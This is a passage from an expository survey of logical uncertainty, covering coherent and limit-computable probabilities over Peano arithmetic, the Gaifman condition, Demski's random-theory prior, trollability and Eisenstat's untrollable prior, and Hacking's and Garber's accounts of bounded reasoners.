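1. Some finite opening sequence of flips raises the chance of success above 0.9. To find one, cover all the successful infinite sequences with non-overlapping openings of total probability less than $s/0.9$. The average success rate across these openings exceeds 0.9, so at least one of them has a rate above 0.9.
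2. Write this opening into the program, and leave only the later flips to chance.
3. Given a sentence $A$, simulate the program on all possible later flips in parallel. Stop when runs with a total probability of at least 0.8 have answered whether $A$ belongs to their completion, and take the majority answer.

The simulation always stops, because the successful runs alone have a total probability above 0.9. If PA proves $A$, every successful run answers "yes", so the "no" votes have a total weight below 0.1 and the majority answer is "yes". If PA refutes $A$, the majority answer is "no" by the same argument. The majority vote uses no randomness, so it is a computable separator for PA, which cannot exist. The majority answers on undecidable sentences may well contradict each other, but a separator only has to be right about theorems and refutable sentences.

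Leonid Levin's "Forbidden Information" extends this conclusion beyond coin flips. Levin considers the hope, which he attributes to Gödel, that informal mathematical insight might settle every question that formal proof leaves open. He proves that a system which settles all sentences up to n bits long, without contradicting PA, contains nearly n bits of information about one specific uncomputable sequence. He then argues that no process in nature could generate so much information about a specific mathematical sequence. This second claim is an unproved thesis about the world, and someone who believes that mathematical insight exceeds computation would reject it.

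### Putnam's two demands and the Gaifman condition

Hilary Putnam made two demands on inductive logic, which aims to describe how to learn from evidence by assigning probabilities to sentences. The language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible, since Putnam regarded a system of inductive logic as the design of a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues take the first demand to require at least the language of arithmetic. If "accessible" means computable, no coherent probability over PA can meet both demands. Mercier and colleagues therefore ask how close to computable such a probability can be, starting with the framework of Gaifman and Snir.

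That framework adds symbols for empirical facts to the language of arithmetic, such as a predicate for "the v-th toss lands heads". Possible worlds differ in how the tosses land, but they all contain the same ordinary natural numbers. Besides the usual rules, the probabilities obey the Gaifman condition:

$$P(\exists x\,F(x)) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P\bigl(F(0) \vee F(1) \vee \dots \vee F(n)\bigr).$$

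Under this condition, the probability that some toss lands heads is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n tosses does. Applying the condition to $\neg F$ shows that the probability that every number has F is the limit of the probability that the first n numbers all have F.

The condition is very natural if the individuals form a list. "All swans are white" then means "the first swan is white, the second swan is white, and so on", so only a non-white swan on the list could make it false. Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows if all worlds have the same listed individuals. Something is F in exactly those worlds where the first individual is F, or the second, or a later one. A measure must therefore give this set of worlds the limit, as n grows, of the weight it gives to the worlds where at least one of the first n individuals is F.

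A coherent probability over PA need not obey the condition. Let α again be "PA is consistent". For each n, PA proves that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1, so each of these statements has probability 1. But α may have probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 belongs to completions whose models contain a non-standard "proof" of 0 = 1.

The Gaifman condition gives the set of such completions probability zero. Mercier and colleagues show how much this implies if $P$ is coherent over PA and satisfies the condition.

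- A true Σ1 sentence has probability 1, because PA proves it. If a Σ1 sentence is false, PA refutes each of its instances, so every finite disjunction of them has probability 0, and so does the sentence.
- A Π1 sentence is the negation of a Σ1 sentence, so it too has probability 1 if true and 0 if false.
- A true Σ2 sentence has a true Π1 instance. The instance has probability 1, and therefore so does the Σ2 sentence. If a Σ2 sentence is false, all its instances are false Π1 sentences with probability 0, and the limit is again 0.

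The same argument continues through every level of the hierarchy, so the only coherent probability over PA that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives every true arithmetical sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The twin prime conjecture, for example, gets either 1 or 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic defines this probability. It is therefore not computable, and no program's successive guesses converge to it, because a formula of arithmetic can define the limit of such guesses.

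Gaifman and Snir knew that their probabilities assign 0 or 1 to every purely arithmetical sentence. They avoid the problem of definability by counting a probability as definable if a formula defines its values on combinations of simple empirical statements, such as "toss 13 lands heads and toss 14 does not". These values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition leaves out the arithmetical sentences that made the language rich.

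The objection matters less for Gaifman and Snir's questions about evidence. They call a prior dogmatic to the extent that it gives consistent sentences probability 0, because no evidence can raise a probability from 0. They prove that, under certain general conditions, two priors that give 0 to the same sentences will almost surely approach each other as evidence accumulates. They also show that avoiding dogmatism about wider classes of sentences requires a more complex prior. All these results, however, assume that the reasoner already knows all of arithmetic and is uncertain only about the empirical world, so they don't address logical uncertainty.

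### Probabilities that a program reaches in the limit

Without the Gaifman condition, much more is possible. Adolf Lindenbaum's construction builds a completion of PA by going through all sentences in order. It adds each sentence unless PA, together with the earlier additions, refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. No program can carry this out directly, because not having found a refutation so far does not mean that none exists. But a program can guess by searching the first s proofs at stage s and provisionally accepting every sentence for which it has found no refutation.

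The guess about the first sentence changes at most once, from "accept" to "reject". Once that guess has settled, the guess about the second sentence changes at most once more, and so on. The guesses about the first n sentences therefore change at most $2^n - 1$ times in total, and each eventually settles on its final value. Such values are limit-computable, which means that a program approaches them by successive guesses without ever indicating how close it is.

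Assigning probability 1 to every sentence in the resulting completion and 0 to every other sentence gives a limit-computable coherent probability. A reasoner using it cannot learn, since every value is already 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several completions from different assumptions about empirical facts and average them with fixed weights. Assumptions about arithmetic would work just as well. For example, if one completion starts from PA and α, another starts from PA and ¬α, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, then α has probability 0.9. A reasoner who comes to accept α can discard the second completion. The conditional probabilities are also limit-computable, since they are ratios of limit-computable numbers.

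Mercier and colleagues do not think such a probability meets Putnam's second demand. At any stage, the current guess may be far from the limit, and there is no way to tell even whether it is too high or too low. They compare this with statistical methods that are exact only for infinitely large samples. Scientists rely on those methods because they know roughly how fast the errors shrink as the sample grows, but a limit-computable probability comes with no such rate.

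Convergence alone guarantees very little. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program whose output on some input is either 0 or 1. A reasoner whose beliefs are coherent only in the limit could be certain of both answers until it had run the program. A limit-computable probability can still be useful if its guesses along the way also meet some standard. For example, a reasoner that sees that the two answers exclude each other can keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 1 long before it knows which is correct.

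### Learning general laws from their instances

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no reasoner can have a property they call Gaifman inductivity if its probabilities are also limit-computable and coherent in the limit. The property is the most attractive part of the full Gaifman condition, and it seems reasonable to ask for. It requires the reasoner's probability for each true Π1 sentence to approach 1 as the reasoner checks more instances. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, for example, its probability should approach 1 as the reasoner checks more even numbers.

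The reason follows from the earlier impossibility proof if we let programs consult a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. With the oracle, a program can decide every Π1 sentence by checking whether a search for a counterexample would halt. It can also compute any limit-computable probability to any desired precision, by checking successive guesses until it finds one from which no later guess differs by more than a given margin.

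Let PA* be PA plus all true Π1 sentences. If a coherent $P$ gives all these sentences probability 1, it is also coherent over PA*. The sentence-by-sentence procedure from the earlier proof, now with the oracle, then computes a completion of PA*. Let D be a program that uses the oracle to check whether this completion contains "D outputs 1", then outputs 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. D's run depends on finitely many facts about which programs halt. PA* proves each of them, so it also proves what D outputs. But the completion contains the opposite claim, which contradicts its being a consistent extension of PA*.

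In July 2013, at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved a related theorem that requires much less coherence. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), if an agent becomes certain of every true Π1 sentence in the limit, and its beliefs have some plausible coherence properties, then its limiting probabilities for some short true Π2 sentences are arbitrarily low. *Some MIRI workshop stuff*, a LessWrong discussion, contains a stronger version in which some true Π2 sentence gets probability 0.

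A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Let $P_n(A)$ be the program's n-th guess for $A$, let $P(A)$ be the limit of these guesses, and let $G$ be the sentence

$$\text{for all } k \ge 1 \text{ and } m \text{ there is an } n > m \text{ with } P_n(G) < 1/k.$$

$G$ is a Π2 sentence. The argument requires only certainty about true Π1 sentences and two coherence properties: the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and "some number has F" is at least as probable as each of its instances.

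Suppose $G$ is false. Then for some particular $k$ and $m$, "$P_n(G) \ge 1/k$ for all $n > m$" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. This sentence implies $\neg G$, so $P(\neg G) = 1$ and $P(G) = 0$. But then the guesses for $G$ must eventually fall below $1/k$, which contradicts that sentence. So $G$ is true. The guesses for $G$ therefore fall below every positive number infinitely often, and since they converge, their limit is 0, which means the reasoner ends up certain that $G$ is false even though it is true.

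More generally, this reasoner gives probability 1 to every true Σ2 sentence, because such a sentence has a true Π1 instance. No limit-computable probability can do this without also giving 1 to some false Σ2 sentences. A crude example is a reasoner that judges all Σ1 and Π1 sentences correctly in the limit, but accepts every sentence of the form "there is an x such that for every y" and rejects every sentence of the form "for every x there is a y". This reasoner has both coherence properties, and it rejects the twin prime conjecture because the conjecture has the second form. The theorem doesn't imply that every limit-computable reasoner must be wrong about twin primes, since $G$ is a sentence about the reasoner's own guesses.

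In the workshop discussion, Mennen thought the theorem was probably not a special case of a result by Gaifman and Snir. Another commenter gave a good reason to agree: Gaifman and Snir's probabilities assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and are therefore undefinable, whereas Sawin's statement is about probabilities that a program can approximate.

Garrabrant and colleagues present the theorem as a conflict between Gaifman inductivity and non-dogmatism, the requirement that a reasoner not hold extreme beliefs about statements it can neither prove nor refute. Read literally, these two requirements conflict even if the probabilities need not be computable. Non-dogmatism over PA requires $P(\alpha) < 1$ because PA does not prove α, but Gaifman inductivity requires $P(\alpha) = 1$ because α is a true Π1 sentence. Sawin and Demski's theorem shows that no limit-computable probability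 assignment satisfies both Gaifman inductivity and a weaker requirement, which allows certainty about unproved truths and only forbids giving any truth probability 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues give up Gaifman inductivity, so their reasoner stays uncertain about some true Π1 sentences forever, however many instances it checks. This seems the best choice, because a reasoner certain of every true Π1 sentence would either be incoherent or have probabilities that no computation could approach. Permanent uncertainty about α is also to be expected from a reasoner that relies on PA alone, because everything PA proves is compatible with α being false.

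### Theories that change by trial and error

Mathematicians sometimes withdraw an axiom after it has led to a contradiction, as they did with the early axioms of set theory. Robert Jeroslow's experimental logics (1975) model this practice. At each stage, a program determines which strings of symbols it accepts as proofs of which sentences, and it may later withdraw its acceptance. A sentence is a theorem if the program eventually accepts a proof of it permanently. An ordinary effectively axiomatised theory is the special case in which the program never withdraws anything. An experimental logic is convergent if the program does not accept and withdraw any sentence infinitely often, and its set of theorems is then limit-computable.

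A system that can revise its theorems can escape Rosser's theorem. The guesses in Lindenbaum's construction form a convergent experimental logic whose theorems extend PA and are both consistent and complete. Savelyev (2022), in *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, nonetheless proves analogues of both of Gödel's theorems for systems in which a program may list a sentence and later withdraw it. His standard example is the set of polynomial equations that have no solution in whole numbers. A program can list each equation and remove it if a solution turns up. Since Lindenbaum's completion exists, any such analogue of the first theorem must assume more than consistency. Savelyev's claim to be the first to extend the second theorem beyond computable systems is doubtful, because Mercier and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Conden Chao and Payam Seraji on the second theorem for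 theories with definable but not necessarily computable axioms.

Jeroslow showed that a consistent, convergent experimental logic that extends PA always leaves some true Π1 sentence unproved. If the logic proved all true Π1 sentences, it would prove every theorem of PA* and, being consistent, nothing that PA* refutes. The sentences it proves are limit-computable, so a program with the halting oracle could decide which they are. That program would be a separator for PA*, and as before, a program D that consulted the separator and did the opposite would produce a contradiction.

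A logic that also settles every question is worse off. There is a true Π1 sentence that it does not prove, so it proves the negation, a false Σ1 sentence. It therefore implies that a certain program halts, although the program runs forever. Running the program can never refute this, because however long it has run, it might still halt later.

Savelyev is motivated by the mathematical output of humanity, in an idealised limit where mathematicians go on forever and eventually stop changing their minds about each sentence. If a computer could simulate this process and the results were consistent and included PA, Jeroslow's theorem would apply. There would then be a true sentence, of the kind that a single counterexample could refute, that mathematicians would never permanently accept. Whether human mathematics has these properties is an open question that the theorem cannot settle.

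## Priors over first-order theories, and learning from proofs

A weighted average of a few completions of PA is a coherent probability that a program can approach in the limit, but someone has to choose the completions and their weights. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) leaves the choice to a random process that writes a theory one sentence at a time. The result is a prior, the probabilities a reasoner starts with before it has any evidence.

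### Writing a theory at random

The process repeats two steps forever:

1. Draw a sentence by choosing its symbols at random. Every sentence has a positive chance, and long sentences tend to be rarer than short ones. To name a variable, for example, the process adds digits to a subscript, with a chance of 1/11 for each digit and 1/11 for stopping.
2. Keep the sentence unless it contradicts the sentences already kept.

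The prior probability $P(A)$ is the probability that the process ever keeps $A$.

If the kept sentences never contradict $A$, each draw has the same positive chance of producing $A$, so the process eventually draws and keeps it with probability 1. If they contradict $A$ at some point, they imply $\neg A$, which the process likewise eventually draws and keeps. The process therefore keeps exactly one of $A$ and $\neg A$, so its output is a completion. Since $P(A)$ is the probability that this random completion contains $A$, $P$ is coherent.

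Take again the small theory in which exactly two things exist and each may or may not be F. Suppose the process draws only four sentences: "something is F" and "everything is F" with probability 0.3 each, and their negations, which are one symbol longer, with probability 0.2 each. One run might begin like this:

| Draw | Sentence | Outcome | Number of F things still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something is F | Keep | 1 or 2 |
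| 2 | Nothing is F | Discard | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | Something is F | Keep, adds nothing | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | Not everything is F | Keep | 1 |

After the fourth draw the theory is settled. For both things to be F, the process must either draw "everything is F" first, with probability 0.3, or draw "something is F" first and then "everything is F" before its negation. The second route has probability 0.3 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.18, so the total is 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.28 for neither thing being F and 0.24 for exactly one. "Something is F" therefore has a prior probability of 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72.

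Coherence alone does not determine these weights. Demski's process sets them by favoring short axioms, so the probabilities depend on notation. If the language had a single symbol for "nothing", the sentence "nothing is F" would be shorter and therefore more probable.

For arithmetic, the process can start with the axioms of PA and then produce completions of PA. Any sentence that PA does not refute might be the first one drawn, so it has positive probability. If α is again "PA is consistent", both α and ¬α have positive probability.

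No program can compute this prior, because it is coherent over PA. In particular, no program can always carry out the second step, which requires telling whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. The prior is still uncomputable if the process starts without PA's axioms. A finite part of PA is enough to check computations, and the process may draw that part as its first sentence. Conditioning on that sentence again gives a prior that no program can compute.

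A program can still approximate the prior by sampling. For the $t$-th sample, it builds a theory as above but searches for a contradiction only for time $t$ after each draw, and it stops once it has kept $A$ or $\neg A$. The share of samples that contain $A$ converges to $P(A)$, because every contradiction has a finite proof and undetected ones become rare as $t$ grows. (Read literally, Demski's printed pseudocode also stops when it has drawn $A$ and discarded it. The count would then depend only on the chances of drawing $A$ and $\neg A$.)

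The approximation is arguably closer to a bounded reasoner than the prior is. If a statement's proof is too long to find in time $t$, the program treats the statement like an unprovable one and bases its probability on how well it fits the evidence. Demski expects the probability of a general claim to rise as the program finds more true instances, even if an undiscovered proof settles the claim. He concedes that making this precise would require further assumptions about the approximation.

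He also concedes that the probability of a general claim need not approach 1 as its instances accumulate. The sentence "0 has F, the successor of anything with F has F, and something lacks F" is consistent without an induction axiom for F, so the process draws it first with some positive probability $q$. F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on then all hold, but the general claim that everything has F is false. A reasoner's probability for the general claim is therefore at most $1 - q$, however many instances it has checked. PA's induction scheme rules out this sentence, but α shows the same effect, since PA proves every instance of α and $P(\alpha)$ is still below 1.

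### Random theories and random programs

Demski modelled his prior on Ray Solomonoff's universal prior for predicting sequences of bits. Solomonoff's prior gives each sequence the probability that a universal computer prints it when fed random bits. For any given computable prior, it gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the computable prior does, so someone using it needs at most a fixed amount of extra evidence to reach the same conclusion.

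Solomonoff's prior fails for logic if it is applied directly, with the $n$-th bit encoding whether the $n$-th sentence is true. First, the prior gives weight to many programs whose output violates the laws of logic. Second, Solomonoff's programs must print their bits in order, whereas a program that searches for proofs finds the answer to sentence 40 before the answer to sentence 3 if the proof for sentence 40 is shorter.

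The second problem disappears if programs may print pairs such as "position 40, bit 1" in any order. A program might then print two different bits for the same position, in which case one can keep the first bit, keep the last, or throw the program out. Demski conjectures that the version that throws programs out is roughly equivalent to his own prior when one uses logic to describe sequences, but he only sketches the argument. A program can read random bits as axioms and print whatever follows from them. If the axioms are inconsistent, the program eventually contradicts itself and is thrown out. Conversely, first-order axioms can describe any computation, but the description may be several times as long as the program. "Roughly equivalent" therefore means that either prior needs at most a constant multiple of the evidence that the other needs.

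### A prior that instances can convince

Hutter and colleagues start from requirements instead of a process. The prior must agree with deductive logic where probabilities are 0 or 1, and the probability it gives a true general claim must approach 1 as instances accumulate. They work in higher-order logic, whose quantifiers also range over properties and functions, but interpret it so that compactness still holds.

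The second requirement needs two conditions. For a claim that every number has F, the probability after checking the first $n$ instances is

$$P(\forall x\,F(x) \mid F(0) \wedge \dots \wedge F(n)) = \frac{P(\forall x\,F(x))}{P(F(0) \wedge \dots \wedge F(n))}.$$

This ratio approaches 1 if and only if the general claim has a positive prior probability and the denominator falls to that probability, as the Gaifman condition requires. For example, if the prior is 0.1 and the denominator falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.11, the reasoner's confidence in the claim rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to about 0.91.

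A prior that treats instances as independent coin flips fails here. If each raven is black with probability 1/2 regardless of the others, the claim that all ravens are black has probability 0. Observing black ravens, however many, cannot raise that probability, so the reasoner stays certain that some raven is not black.

Hutter and colleagues therefore require that no possible sentence have probability 0, a condition they name after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot. Its strong form covers every sentence that has a model, which conflicts with the Gaifman condition. In higher-order logic, one sentence can state the axioms of arithmetic together with ¬α. This sentence has non-standard models, so the strong form requires it to have positive probability, but the Gaifman condition requires it to have probability 0. The weaker form covers only sentences with a "separating"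 model, in which any expressible property that fails for some object also fails for an object the language can name.

A prior that meets the weaker form and the Gaifman condition is easy to describe:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model.
2. Choose one such model for each sentence.
3. Give the $i$-th model the weight $1/(i(i+1))$. These weights add up to 1.
4. Let $P(A)$ be the total weight of the chosen models in which $A$ is true.

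The $i$-th sentence on the list has probability at least $1/(i(i+1))$, and the Gaifman condition holds because every chosen model is separating.

No program can carry out the first step or decide which sentences are true in the chosen models. Nor can a program approach the prior through successive guesses. The axioms of arithmetic, written as one sentence, have a positive probability, so guesses that approached the prior would also approach the probabilities conditional on those axioms. Those conditional probabilities are coherent over PA and satisfy the Gaifman condition, so they are not limit-computable. For this reason, Hutter and colleagues call the reasoning agent they outline fictitious, and they leave practical approximations as an open problem. A program can approach Demski's prior, but under that prior the probability of a universal statement need not approach 1 as more of its instances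 are confirmed. The Sawin–Demski theorem shows how hard it is to combine limit-computability with the Gaifman condition.

Hutter and colleagues also explain how to revise a prior when someone supplies probabilities for a few sentences. Several sentences divide the possibilities into cases, according to which of them are true. Among all the coherent assignments $\mu$ that match the supplied values, they choose the one that departs least from the prior $\xi$, measured by the relative entropy

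$$\sum_c \mu(c)\,\log\frac{\mu(c)}{\xi(c)},$$

where $c$ runs over the cases. The solution changes the weights of the cases but keeps the prior's proportions within each case. For example, let $A$ and $B$ be independent with prior probability 1/2 each, and suppose an expert gives "A or B" probability 0.9. The prior gave it 0.75, and $A$ holds in two thirds of that. The revised probability of $A$ is therefore 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. If the expert is certain of "A or B", the probability of $A$ becomes 2/3, which is what ordinary conditioning gives.

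### Learning a theorem by conditioning

A mathematician who sees a proof becomes certain of the theorem, so it is natural to treat the proof as evidence and condition on the theorem. A reasoner with a coherent probability over PA would learn nothing from proofs in PA, because it already gives every theorem probability 1. The prior must therefore be weaker, and a reasonable choice is a propositionally coherent prior, which obeys the rules of probability only for relations that a truth table can verify. The prior must also give every theorem a positive probability, because conditioning on a sentence of probability 0 is undefined.

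Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent and each has probability 1/2, so the four combinations of truth values each have probability 1/4. A proof of "A or B" rules out the case where both are false. $A$ is true in two of the remaining three cases, so its probability rises to 2/3. A proof of "A implies B" instead rules out the case where $A$ is true and $B$ is false. $A$ is then true in one of the remaining three cases and $B$ in two, so the probability of $A$ falls to 1/3 and the probability of $B$ rises to 2/3.

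The fall is not peculiar to this example. If $x$ is false, "x implies y" is automatically true. If $x$ is true, it holds only when $y$ does. A proof of the implication therefore multiplies the odds of $x$ by the probability of $y$ given $x$:

$$\frac{P(x \mid x \to y)}{P(\neg x \mid x \to y)} = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(x)}{P(\neg x)}.$$

This is often sensible. The axiom of choice implies that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who finds this conclusion incredible may well trust the axiom less after seeing the proof.

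### Whoever chooses the proofs can choose the belief

The same formula makes the reasoner easy to manipulate. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski considers a "troll" who shows the reasoner only valid proofs but chooses which ones and in what order. The simplest version of his argument, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes a prior that is computable, propositionally coherent and assigns positive probability to every theorem of PA. The reasoner conditions on each theorem as it arrives. Let $x$ be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

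1. Some theorem $t$ of PA has a probability of at most 2/3 given $x$. Otherwise these computable probabilities would yield a separator for PA.
2. Since $t$ is a theorem, so is "x implies t". The troll shows the reasoner a proof of this implication and keeps quiet about $t$ itself.
3. The odds of $x$ fall to at most two thirds of their former value.
4. The updated probabilities meet the same assumptions as the prior, so the troll can find another theorem and repeat the trick.

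Demski halves the odds at each step, which requires exact comparisons with 1/2. A looser bound of 2/3 works just as well and needs only approximate values. If the odds start even, seventeen such theorems reduce the probability of $x$ to about 0.001. The troll raises it again by applying the same method to $\neg x$.

If PA proves or refutes $x$, the swings in the probability of $x$ end when the troll reveals the proof, though until then the reasoner may be almost certain of the wrong answer. If $x$ is undecidable in PA, the swings can go on forever, provided the prior gives a positive probability to every sentence that PA does not refute. Under such a prior, no finite set of theorems can move the probability of $x$ to 0 or 1.

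A reader of the post asked whether following every proof about $x$ with a proof about $\neg x$ would solve the problem, since the belief might then stay within a limited range. The argument doesn't rule this out, and Demski hoped that the belief would converge under many orderings of the proofs. But he worried more about reasoners misleading themselves than about hostile outsiders, since a reasoner also chooses which proofs to look for. For example, a mathematician who spends years deriving surprising consequences of a conjecture, and never looks at the consequences of its negation, has picked a biased sample of theorems.

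Another suggestion was that the reasoner should account for how the troll selects its proofs. If someone shows you only the blue balls from a pit, you should not conclude that most of the balls are blue. Demski had no good model of this at the time. His follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, argues that trolling is fairly easy. A troll without the computing power to find implications that halve the odds can use weaker ones. If each reduces the odds by 1%, 69 of them together halve the odds.

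Demski originally hoped to avoid such problems by conditioning on "PA proves $t$" instead of on $t$, because a reasoner planning ahead should approve of the way it will later respond to a proof. He used a provability logic called GLS, which includes the principle that whatever PA proves is true. The manipulation still works, but it now directly targets the statement "PA does not refute $x$". A suitable implication halves the odds of that statement, and since $x$ implies it in GLS, the probability of $x$ can't exceed that statement's probability. Demski's later *Questioning GLS-Coherence* calls the choice of GLS as a model of bounded rationality highly questionable. Giving up GLS doesn't protect the reasoner from manipulation, because the simpler argument doesn't use it.

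### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that no troll can manipulate without limit. *An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes it, starting from the random process of 2012 with a weaker test for discarding sentences. The process draws each sentence $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$ and keeps it unless a truth table shows that it contradicts those already kept. A program can carry out this test, so it can compute the resulting probabilities as precisely as required.

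Eisenstat's new idea is to treat the random sequence as the order in which the reasoner sees theorems proved. When the fifth proof it sees is of a sentence $s$, the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is $s$", not just on "$s$ is true". This removes the troll's advantage. If $x$ is false, "$x$ implies $t$" must be true, so for a reasoner that conditions only on truth, a proof of the implication always counts against $x$. In Eisenstat's approach it need not, because the falsity of $x$ doesn't guarantee that the implication comes next in the sequence.

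After each proof, the reasoner's probability for $x$ is the chance that the process, continued from the sentences announced so far, will keep $x$. As long as those sentences do not settle $x$, the next draw may be $x$ itself, with probability at least $\mu(x)$, or $\neg x$, with probability at least $\mu(\neg x)$. Therefore

$$\mu(x) \le P(x) \le 1 - \mu(\neg x),$$

whatever the troll has shown.

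Suppose the reasoner has just seen "A implies B" and the process will draw only $A$, $\neg A$, $B$ and $\neg B$, with probability 1/4 each. If it draws $A$ first, $A$ is true. If it draws $\neg A$ or $\neg B$ first, $A$ is false. If it draws $B$ first, the implication has no further effect and $A$ is true with probability 1/2. The probability of $A$ is therefore 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 under ordinary conditioning. The gap grows with more implications. Ten proofs that $A$ implies ten different sentences, all independent at 1/2, would reduce the probability of $A$ to 1/1025 under ordinary conditioning, but Eisenstat's reasoner never assigns $A$ a probability below $\mu(A)$.

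Its probabilities also converge, even for undecidable sentences. An informal version of the proof starts with a finite set of sentences that contains $x$ and is so large that the process will almost certainly draw $x$ before anything outside the set. When the process draws $x$, it either keeps $x$ or discards it because the earlier sentences imply $\neg x$, so $x$ is then settled. New theorems can therefore change the probability of $x$ noticeably only by excluding combinations of truth values for the sentences in the set. There are finitely many combinations, so after some point the theorems exclude no more of them, and the probability of $x$ barely moves.

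The limit depends on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, but not on their order. If it sees all the theorems of PA and nothing else, a sentence contradicts the announcements exactly when PA refutes it. The limit is then Demski's original prior, started from the axioms of PA. Eisenstat's construction therefore gives a sequence of computable priors that approach this coherent but uncomputable prior as proofs arrive. The limit generalises as little as Demski's prior does, so the reasoner never becomes certain of α.

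The protection against trolls is weak for most sentences. Since the values of $\mu$ add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a value of 0.01 or more, and the bound lets the probabilities of all the others fall below 0.01. If each symbol has a chance of 1/10, a conjecture 50 symbols long has a lower bound of about $10^{-50}$. A reader commenting on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn presentation of the result, objected that a long family of similar sentences, such as the successive steps of an induction, gets no common protection. Another asked whether beliefs that can swing so widely are informative about an unproved statement. Convergence partly answers this, because each swing must eventually die out, but there is no general indication of when.

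The reasoner also never learns that a troll is choosing the proofs, although the troll can no longer move the reasoner's probabilities without limit. It always assumes that announcements come from the fixed distribution $\mu$, so even after a thousand proofs selected to discredit $x$, it expects the next one to be a random draw.

Truth tables treat a quantified sentence as a single unit, so the reasoner may give different probabilities to "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" until it is told that they are equivalent. Even the propositional test can take time exponential in the number of sentences involved. Nothing in the construction leads the reasoner to give a distant digit of pi a 1/10 chance of being 7 after it has seen a million earlier digits. Demski still regarded logical induction, which updates through market prices instead of conditioning, as the best available treatment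 of logical uncertainty.

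## Probabilities for reasoners who do not see every consequence

Philosophers were looking for standards weaker than coherence decades before Eisenstat's prior, and their usual example was also a digit of pi. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the best-known foundation of personal probability, raised the example in 1967 as a difficulty for his own theory. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) quote the passage in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*. Coherence requires certainty about every digit of pi, so anyone who has to bet on a remote digit can comply with the theory only by computing it, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than they could win. Savage wrote that "some departures from theory are inevitable, and some even laudable". He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not prove, that any attempt would lead to paradox.

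The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone, and came to call them dynamic. In chess, one of his examples, the position determines whether White can force a win, so an omniscient player would never be in doubt. A real player might put the chance of a forced win at 0.6 after a glance and at 0.9 after ten minutes of analysis, without having observed anything new. Similarly, the probability that a particular digit of pi is 7 can be 1/10 before someone computes the digit and 0 or 1 afterwards. This account describes how probabilities change as people think, but it does not yet specify which combinations of probabilities are acceptable after the player's first glance.

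### Worlds the agent has not ruled out

*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) opens with Savage's example. Hacking's remedy is to count a sentence as possible for an agent if the agent does not know that it is false. An agent may know $A$ and know that $A$ implies $B$, but not know $B$ because it has never put the two together. In that case "not $B$" is still possible for it.

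An assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence the agent has priced is a personal world if the agent has not ruled it out. The agent's prices are acceptable if the personal worlds can be given weights that add up to 1, so that the price of each sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true. This is the representation theorem for coherent probabilities with personal worlds in place of completions.

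For the $10^{100}$-th digit of pi, the agent has ten personal worlds, one for each digit. PA refutes nine of them, but the agent does not know which nine, so a price of 0.10 for each digit is acceptable. If the agent knows that only one digit can be right, a price of 0.20 for each is unacceptable. The betting argument supports exactly this standard if its cases include the personal worlds, because a bookmaker can then make the agent lose in every case only if the agent's prices are unacceptable.

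An agent that finds a proof rules out some of its worlds and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is conditioning again, so someone who chooses which proofs to show the agent, as Demski's troll does, can still mislead it.

The standard also places very few constraints on an agent that is bad at logic. If the agent has never noticed that a digit can't be both 3 and 7, it may price "the digit is 3" and "the digit is 7" at 0.90 each. If it has ruled out nothing, any prices between 0 and 1 are acceptable. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what then remains of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices.

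### Entailment as a sentence of its own

Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) assumes that reasoners have a fixed minimum of logical competence. Garber wanted to explain how a fact that is already known can support a theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra shift from general relativity, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But the fact about Mercury, $E$, already had probability 1, so $P(T \mid E) = P(T)$ and $E$ could not support the theory, $T$. Garber's answer is that the support came from Einstein's discovery that $T$ entails $E$.

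Garber's agent knows all of propositional logic. It treats "$T$ entails $E$", written $T \vdash E$, as an atomic sentence, a unit whose inner structure propositional logic ignores. Its probability can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1. One rule gives the new sentence some of its meaning:

$$P\bigl(T \wedge (T \vdash E) \wedge E\bigr) = P\bigl(T \wedge (T \vdash E)\bigr).$$

Under this rule, the agent gives no weight to the case where $T$ is true and entails $E$ but $E$ is false.

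If $E$ is already certain, the rule holds automatically and puts no limit on what the discovery does to $T$. Two agents who both start with a probability of 0.3 for $T$ can react in opposite ways:

| | T true, entails E | T true, does not | T false, entails E | T false, does not | P(T) after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2/0.4 = 0.50 |
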